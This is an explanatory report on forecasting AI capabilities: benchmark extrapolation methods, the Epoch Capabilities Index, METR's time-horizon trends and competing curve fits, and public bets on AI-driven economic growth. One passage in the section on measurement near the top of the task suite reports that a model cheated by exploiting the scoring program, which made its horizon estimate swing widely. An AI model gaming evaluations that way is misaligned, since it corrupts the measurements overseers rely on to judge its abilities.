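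### Tests of extrapolation methods

Researchers have also tested extrapolation by hiding some of the results and predicting them from the rest. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted S-curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and by about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Single tasks sometimes improve suddenly or not at all, and an average smooths over these differences. All the models were from before 2024, so the test is weak evidence about the reasoning models that came later.

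*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. The simplest uses an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date. A two-step method first extends a straight-line trend in general ability, then uses an S-curve to convert that ability into a score. One measure of ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of benchmark scores, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. Each of these three approaches can start from either the release date or training compute, making six in all.

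Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups by date. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points. This error is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
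|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The most accurate method started from the date and used the principal component. Predicting general ability first probably helps because each step can use more data. A forecaster can extend the line using models not tested on the target benchmark, and fit the S-curve using every tested model, including those behind the frontier. The best method still missed by 8 points, and some test periods were only two months long. The errors would probably be larger over a year or more.

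Pimpale and colleagues then used Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, because these ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. They made two forecasts for each of two benchmarks. The lower one assumed the simple software they had built to let a model use a computer, and the higher one assumed the best published setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with their software and 62.2% with the best public setup. For that benchmark, they predicted 54% with the simple software and 87% with the best setup. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they made one forecast of 0.73, on a scale where human experts score 1.

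SWE-bench Verified has the clearest public record for checking these forecasts. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the best score as 80.9%, so the higher forecast was 6 points too high. The lower forecast can't fairly be compared with that figure, because companies tune their own setups. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might instead be too low, because they had fitted it mostly to models from before the spread of reasoning models. Faulty problems in the benchmark probably held the score down, as described earlier.

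They also predicted when the best score would reach 90%, with a central date of March 2026 and a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was 80.9% in February, and a company blog reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, so models crossed 90% within a few months of the central date. When scores are rising quickly, a forecast can miss the score on a given date by several points and still be nearly right about when a score will be reached.

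### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives forecasters a longer trend line to extend. It uses models that have taken more than one test to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. The index uses the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. With α set to 1, the third model's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's, so the hard test is four units harder. A score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, so the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

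The formula alone does not fix where the scale starts, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. They also left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these models add little to the links between benchmarks.

A computer search found that the best place for a single bend in the frontier's line was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as steep. On Epoch AI's published scale, those slopes are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. A forecast that kept the old slope would have been 0.34 units too low after one year. On a benchmark with α = 1 and a true score of 50%, that forecast would have been 42%.

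The method may have produced part of the bend. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no speed-up, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The speed-up in the real data was also just below the twofold threshold they had set. Separately, they drew a line using only data from before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date, just before the first reasoning models, as the worst case for the line.

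The faster rate has continued. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. That is about 16 points a year, with no clear slowdown or further speed-up in the index since GPT-5. In January 2026 the top score was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the recent rate was 15.5 points a year. Extending that rate from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 gives about 166 for early September 2026, one point below GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new scores arrive, which shifts old values slightly and could alone account for a one-point error.

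### When there is no line to fit

An accurate forecast of the index does not guarantee accurate forecasts of new benchmarks. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launch. Scores on MATH had taken about three and a half years to rise from 7% to 95%.

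When the test launched, a forecaster had only one useful score and couldn't estimate a slope from it. A second low score would have helped little, because a short test measures low success rates imprecisely. If a model solves 2 of 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. In log-odds, that interval is as wide as the range from 50% to 97%. Such low scores are compatible with both saturation within a year and many years of slow progress.

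The index has the same weakness. If every model is far below a benchmark's difficulty, all their scores are close to zero, and it is hard to tell how far below they are. With α = 1 in the formula, a model five units below the difficulty scores 0.7% and one seven units below scores 0.1%. On 50 problems, both would usually score zero. Ho and colleagues thought that their method probably made the newest benchmarks look harder than they were. In January 2026, an index score of 169 seemed to correspond to about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Astra, with an index score of 167, got above 97% on the hardest tier. Part of that gap may come from the correction of faulty problems, but the result is consistent with the benchmark having looked harder than it was.

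Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to a high level even faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 as 0.5%. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, but the foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

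Nobody could have drawn a meaningful line for this benchmark until July. A line through the log-odds of the first two scores gives about 65% for September 3, close to the actual 62.7%, while a line through the plain percentages gives about 40%. Both calculations use hindsight, and two points are too few to estimate the likely error. A forecaster who chose log-odds in advance would still have had only six weeks' warning.

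### How large the errors were and which way they ran

The table includes only forecasts that people made before the result. A positive error means that the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast score | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By judgement** | | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −38 |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10 |
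| MATH, July 2025 (Wei) | 2021 | 30% | at least 95% | −65 or more |
| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | +3 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 2022 | 82% | 86.4% | −4 |
| MATH, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | −5 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | −14 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (expert panel) | 2025 | 14% | at least 33% | −19 or more |
| **By extending a line** | | | | |
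| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt's literal line) | 2022 | 85.1% | 69.6% | +15 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (no slowdown) | 2022 | 89% | 86.4% | +3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 2025 | 87% | 80.9% | +6 |

Seven of the eight judgement-based forecasts were too low, typically by 10 to 20 points for forecasts about a year ahead. The largest errors were on MATH when its scores were still close to zero. The three straight-line forecasts were all too high, by 3 to 15 points. Three forecasts are too few to establish a general bias, and lines drawn for MATH in 2021 would have been about 40 points too low because a new method then caused a jump in scores. The line drawn a year later extended that jump as if it were a steady rate.

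The eight judgements are not independent, because half concern MATH and Hypermind supplied four. People are also more likely to write about a benchmark where scores rose surprisingly fast than about one where they rose slowly, such as the altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest, whose scores the forecasters overestimated.

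## Task-length trends: three curves fitted to the same data, and what followed

METR's time horizon tests extrapolation more cleanly than benchmark scores do, because it has no maximum and METR published the trend before most of the results that test it. Forecasters have fitted three curves to it: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, an S-curve that had already begun to flatten, and a curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. By February 2026, the straight line was almost four times too low and the S-curve was slightly further off. The best-known upward-bending forecast was almost four times too high, although it was for the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one.

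### How METR timed the tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which announced the study in March 2025, METR explains that it measured task length because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together.

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data by inferring the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

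Professionals with about five years of experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the length would be two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

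Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Average success fell steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, which explained roughly 80% of the variation in success between tasks. The horizons from METR's logistic fits rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. The line fitted to the frontier models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

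Some of the improvement came from models noticing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model, had this cause.

METR also checked whether the trend depended on how tidy the tasks were. It scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Measured task length also depends on whose time is used. When METR gave people real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times, so a "one-hour task" on the chart means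 one hour for a skilled person new to the project.

### The seven-month line after a year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced on 24 February 2025, was the leading model when the study appeared and had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Extending the line from there at 207 days per doubling gives 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or 3.2 hours, for 5 February 2026. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that day, at about 12 hours.

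The table repeats the calculation for other models and adds a second line with the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024. METR moved to a revised task suite in January 2026, so some models have two measurements.

| Model | Date | 207-day line | 143-day line | Measured, old suite | Measured, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
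| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.7 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | 3.8 hours | 7.0 hours | | at least 16 hours |

On 19 November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was within 10% of the seven-month line's prediction on the suite METR was then using, and the faster line's prediction was too high. Five days later, Opus 4.5's time horizon was almost twice what the seven-month line predicted, and by February the measured horizon was nearly four times the prediction. The rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours is equivalent to one doubling every 97 days.

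The uncertainty METR gave for its slope is too small to explain the forecast's error. Doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the ends of the 95% interval, give 4.2 and 2.7 hours for February. The measurement is also very uncertain, but the line's forecast of 3.2 hours is still below the interval for Opus 4.6, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. The 143-day line's forecast is just inside that interval.

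The change of task suite explains only a small part of the error. The 60-minute and 12-hour figures were both measured on the revised suite, but the 207-day doubling time comes from the old one. Costa's conversion between the suites would shorten the doubling time to 171 days, and the line would then reach 4.1 hours, still below the interval.

Kwa and colleagues had noted that o3 was above the long-run line, a sign of a faster trend. They calculated that if the 2024–25 pace continued, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027, or even in late 2026, instead of mid-2029. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. Their caution was reasonable, but the faster trend gave the better forecast.

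Other forecasters gave the recent pace more weight. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the revised suite, a 135-day doubling time gives a horizon of 9.1 hours for Opus 4.6, well within the measured range. The same calculation gives 5.8 hours on the old suite, the only one in use when Greenblatt wrote.

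His post also says that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling, and thought they might mean an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so a forecast of eight hours by August would have been much too high for that month and about half a year early.

On 29 January 2026, METR published doubling times of 131 and 89 days on the revised suite. The release of Opus 4.6 a week later, 73 days after Opus 4.5, allowed a short test of both. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the two slopes give 7.8 and 9.4 hours, both somewhat below Opus 4.6's measured time horizon but inside its interval. A straight line therefore still fit the data well once METR had changed the slope. But the earlier 207-day slope was based on six years of data, and the later revision didn't help anyone who had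 relied on it in early 2025.

### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. Theirs is the Wharton curve that Alexander listed among his misidentified S-curves. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

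where h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. METR had tried an S-curve too and reported that its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month stops rising and begins to fall, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

Ge and colleagues found a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, these correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Despite its size, the difference is weak evidence for the S-curve, for reasons they mostly acknowledge.

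Ge and colleagues calculated the errors on raw horizons, so the largest horizons dominate. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 32 minutes, which adds about 1,000 to the sum of squares. The same miss on GPT-4, whose horizon is about five minutes, adds 1. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the two misses count equally. The comparison therefore used the quantity that the S-curve, but not METR's line, had been fitted to minimize. Ge and colleagues also measured both errors on the same 15 models they had used for fitting, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two.

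The curves can be tested against models released after the data set ends. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Since the S-curve follows the data closely, its ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data set, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, quoted that score on 3 January, five weeks before the date on the preprint.

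The result for Opus 4.5 could not refute the curve alone, because its 95% interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 does refute it, since it is about three and a half times the curve's ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, at 5 hours, is well above that ceiling. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint.

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which was less pessimistic. It separates a language model's basic ability from what reasoning adds:

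h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

where b and r are S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fit puts the inflection point for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The seven-month line reaches only about five hours by that July, so this model had also fallen well behind by February.

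### What multiplying S-curves can and can't do

To explain how a plateau could follow years of exponential growth, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about S-curves multiplied together. The simplified model is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where x is time, k is the number of technologies and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between their inflection points. The theorem puts upper and lower bounds on f in three periods:

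- Up to x = 0, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), which is exponential growth.
- From then until the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), so it still grows quickly, but by a shrinking percentage.
- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

Each S-curve multiplies the total by e, or about 2.7, per unit of time well before its inflection point, and by almost exactly 1 well after it. With three technologies, growth per unit of time therefore falls from about 20-fold to 7.4-fold, then to 2.7-fold, and finally stops.

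This differs from the earlier example in which four training methods kept ability on a straight line. There, a method contributed nothing until it arrived, so a new one could replace the growth that an old one had lost. In the theorem, all k technologies are already growing exponentially at the start, and nothing arrives later. The growth rate of f is the sum of the terms 1 − σ(x − iα), each of which falls as time passes. A product of this kind can only slow down in percentage terms. It cannot produce a speed-up like the one in METR's data from 2024. (The two-part regression model can, because reasoning enters it as an addition to 1 and is switched on only for reasoning models.)

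Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions guarantee an eventual plateau, and they defer to experts in the field on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. They write that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Results from later models refuted their fitted curve but not their more modest claim about fragility. In November 2025, fifteen data points fit both an exponential and an S-curve, and a forecaster who chose the S-curve for its smaller error would have been wrong within a week.

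### A curve that bends upward

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before, mainly because AI systems will help to build their successors. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T/(1 − r). With T at 207 days and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 2,070 days, or 5.7 years. An infinite horizon can be meaningful. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI would technically have one if it could do any task a person can, however long.

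The best-known forecast of this type is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI soon takes over AI research. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, LessWrong users commenting on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared it with the scenario. One commenter took the upward-bending line on the *AI 2027* chart to mean an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. The commenter didn't see how any model could reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

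No model reached the projected 80% horizon of four hours in time. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 63 minutes. Growing from 20 minutes to four hours would have taken 3.6 doublings, but the horizon doubled only 1.7 times, even with an extra month or so. Another commenter made a similar comparison for SWE-bench Verified. The best score was about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared, and the scenario projected 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was about 75%, a gain of 11 points instead of 21. On both measures, progress was fast but roughly half the scenario's pace.

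The 50% horizons over the same period are consistent with either a steeper exponential trend or one that keeps accelerating. They rose twelvefold in 346 days, which fits a constant doubling time of 97 days. The rise fits equally well if the first doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. After another year, the first curve gives about 165 hours and the second about 930. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the results that could distinguish the curves are outside the range of its tasks.

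Researchers can also look for a bend by measuring the process that is expected to cause it. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported on 5 November how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the time horizon remains exponential in the index, as Ho and colleagues found, this faster growth cuts the horizon's doubling time almost in half.

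METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and put the overall acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times. METR also gave two reasons to expect the true figure to be lower. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

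In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a twofold speed-up puts reality several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. On this reading, the scenario, which had overestimated progress on task length at the end of 2025, underestimated research speed a year later. The acceleration, thezvi adds, depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. That fits Epoch AI's public index, which showed no further speed-up between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

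Others expected the fast trend to slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 230 days), and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could multiply their spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it takes a sizable share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The horizons up to March 2026 show no sign of a slowdown, but there are too few reliable measurements after that to test the forecast.

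### Measuring near the top of the task suite

The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Estimating a 50% horizon well requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length where the suite has few tasks or none, so the estimate depends on how steeply the analyst lets the curve fall.

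In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization used in its curve fitting, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. METR found that the fix changed the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. This error is small compared with a fourfold miss, but an error that grows with the horizon also changes the slope of the trend line.

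In June 2026, cheating caused a much larger disagreement. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Analysts can count an attempt that passes by exploiting the scoring program as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Near the top of the suite, a few such decisions determine where the curve crosses 50%. At a doubling time of 97 days, the range from 11 to 270 hours equals about 15 months of progress, so this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the three shapes.

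In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to alarm over the Mythos result in May 2026, Marcus objected that the chart had reached its limit only at the 50% success level, and that the same tasks could still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon is easier to measure, since about an hour is well within the suite's range of task lengths. It also grew more slowly, rising from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 63 minutes for Opus 4.6, a doubling every 137 days, even though the second figure comes from the suite that gave recent models higher scores.

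The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened at the same time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was between five and six times its 80% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was about 14 times as long on METR's first estimates. Perhaps newer models can now sometimes finish very long tasks but are still unreliable on medium ones. The fitted curve may instead be too flat for the suite's longest tasks, which would inflate the 50% figure and explain part of the straight line's fourfold miss. The trend also underpredicts the 80% horizon, though by less. The 204-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for that horizon predicts 46 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's estimate of 63.

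Leaving out the doubtful values can also distort the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of omitting models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it fits the line. Near the limit, this rule keeps models whose estimates happened to come out low and drops those whose estimates came out high. If better models keep arriving, the fitted line will bend down even if the trend in their true horizons does not.

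### Which parts of the trend are solid

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the slope more trustworthy than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that many professionals fail is probably harder than one would estimate from the times of those who succeed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

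The slope doesn't change because such an error stretches all the tasks by the same factor, which raises every model's horizon by that factor. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Stronger professionals finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

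Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did not challenge the exponential growth but questioned whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose the shape instead, using

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI system and f is a flexible curve that can only rise. All 26 systems share the same β and f. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Their method also predicted held-out results better than METR's formula did.

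A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so models crossed this easier range during the period when the trend first steepened. Part of that early speed-up may reflect the tasks. The later rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours lies entirely above the easier range, so the same effect can't explain why the seven-month line was too low.

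The chart that Nguyen and Fithian analysed ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the update as adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

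In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the difference is already visible inside AI companies. He compared the charts with OpenAI's data on its own staff's research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. The comparison doesn't refute the trend on METR's tasks, because work inside a company differs from them in subject, instructions and grading, and four months is a short record. But it is relevant to forecasts that use the trend to predict when AI will automate research, since those forecasts depend on the slope being similar for work that no program can grade.

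## What a public bet records about a forecaster's beliefs

Forecasters who disagree about AI's effect on the economy can bet on economic growth, as five people did in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that, before the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. US output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so the first side is betting on growth roughly seven times faster than usual.

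### From odds to a probability

The odds are 4:1, so each dollar from the fast-growth side stands against four from the other. If a bettor risks s dollars to win S dollars and thinks the chance of winning is p, the expected gain is

pS − (1 − p)s.

This is zero when p = s/(s + S), the implied probability of the bet. At 4:1 it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Accepting a bet only gives a bound on what someone believes. MacAskill's part of the bet is $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, so his expected gain in dollars is 50,000p − 10,000, where p is the probability he gives to winning. The 20% is the break-even probability, not either side's forecast. MacAskill would accept at any probability above it, expecting to gain $500 at 21% and $35,000 at 90%. Moll would accept if he thought MacAskill's chance was below 20%, even if he put it at one in a million.

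Knowing which offers someone refused would narrow the range. Someone who accepts 4:1 but turns down 2:1 probably puts the probability between 20% and 33%, the probabilities implied by the two offers. But people rarely publish the offers they refused. They also have little reason to bet at odds close to their own belief, since the expected gain there is close to zero. People are keenest to bet when their belief is far from the implied probability, and those bets reveal the least about what they believe.

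### How the growth bet decides a winner

The terms of the bet in Moll's *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) show how much detail usable resolution criteria need. The bet uses quarterly, seasonally adjusted real GDP per capita, as published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, this figure is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier.

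Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and then recovers to 98 within a year. Output has grown 15.3% in that year but is still 2% below its old peak, so the growth doesn't count. Another clause restricts "per capita" to human beings. If official statistics counted AI systems in the population, the larger denominator could hide an enormous boom.

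The BEA revises its estimates, so if a release shows a close result, between 14.5% and 15.5% growth, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Outside that range, the first qualifying release settles the bet at once, so a first estimate of 16% would win the bet even if the bureau later cut it to 13%. Moll and Ho win if no release has qualified by early 2034, when the BEA first publishes its figure for the end of 2033. A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

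All payments are in August 2026 dollars, adjusted by the consumer price index. If prices doubled before settlement, MacAskill would owe Moll $20,000 instead of $10,000. No third party holds the money in escrow, so the bettors rely on each other's honour and concern for their reputations. They split the total into three bets between pairs, so each person knows who owes what. Ho has the most at risk, with $100,000 against each of Albanie and Cohen.

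Even careful criteria can miss the disagreement behind the bet. If output per person grew by 14% a year for three years, it would rise by 48%, a transformation by any ordinary standard, and the fast-growth side would still lose. The threshold is close to the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic's economists modelled in 2026, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* gives that scenario's growth rate as 15% a year and stresses that the scenario is not a prediction. That rate is for total output, so if the population grew by 0.5% a year, output per person would grow by about 14.4%, just short of the threshold. Someone could therefore consider Anthropic's extreme scenario fairly likely and still take Moll's side.

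An earlier growth bet deals with this problem by relying on judgement. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044. The economist Bryan Caplan is betting that it won't, but he also decides whether it is "plausible" that the conditions for Karnofsky's victory have been met. One condition concerns a very large rise in world output, in real terms and not just in the official figures. Relying on Caplan's judgement protects Karnofsky from misleading statistics, but only if Caplan judges honestly against his own interest.

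Another of Caplan's bets shows how easily the result can depend on a date. In 2008 he bet that no large member would officially leave the European Union before 2020. British voters chose to leave in 2016, but the departure took effect on 31 January 2020, so he won by about 30 days. Readers of his blog, Bet On It, pointed out that the argument had been about whether the EU was close to collapse. If Britain had left a month earlier, Caplan would have lost the bet, but that would not have made his opponent right about a collapse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, such losses are common enough that users of prediction markets have a rude name for the people who suffer them.

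### How much one outcome should count

The winner of a bet takes the whole stake, even if the loser's forecast was nearly as good. The logarithmic score gives credit in proportion to the evidence. A forecaster who gave an event probability p scores

ln p if it happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who was certain scores 0, the best possible score, if right and minus infinity if wrong. The rule rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p.

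Suppose one forecaster gives the 15% growth a probability of 20% and another gives it 10%.

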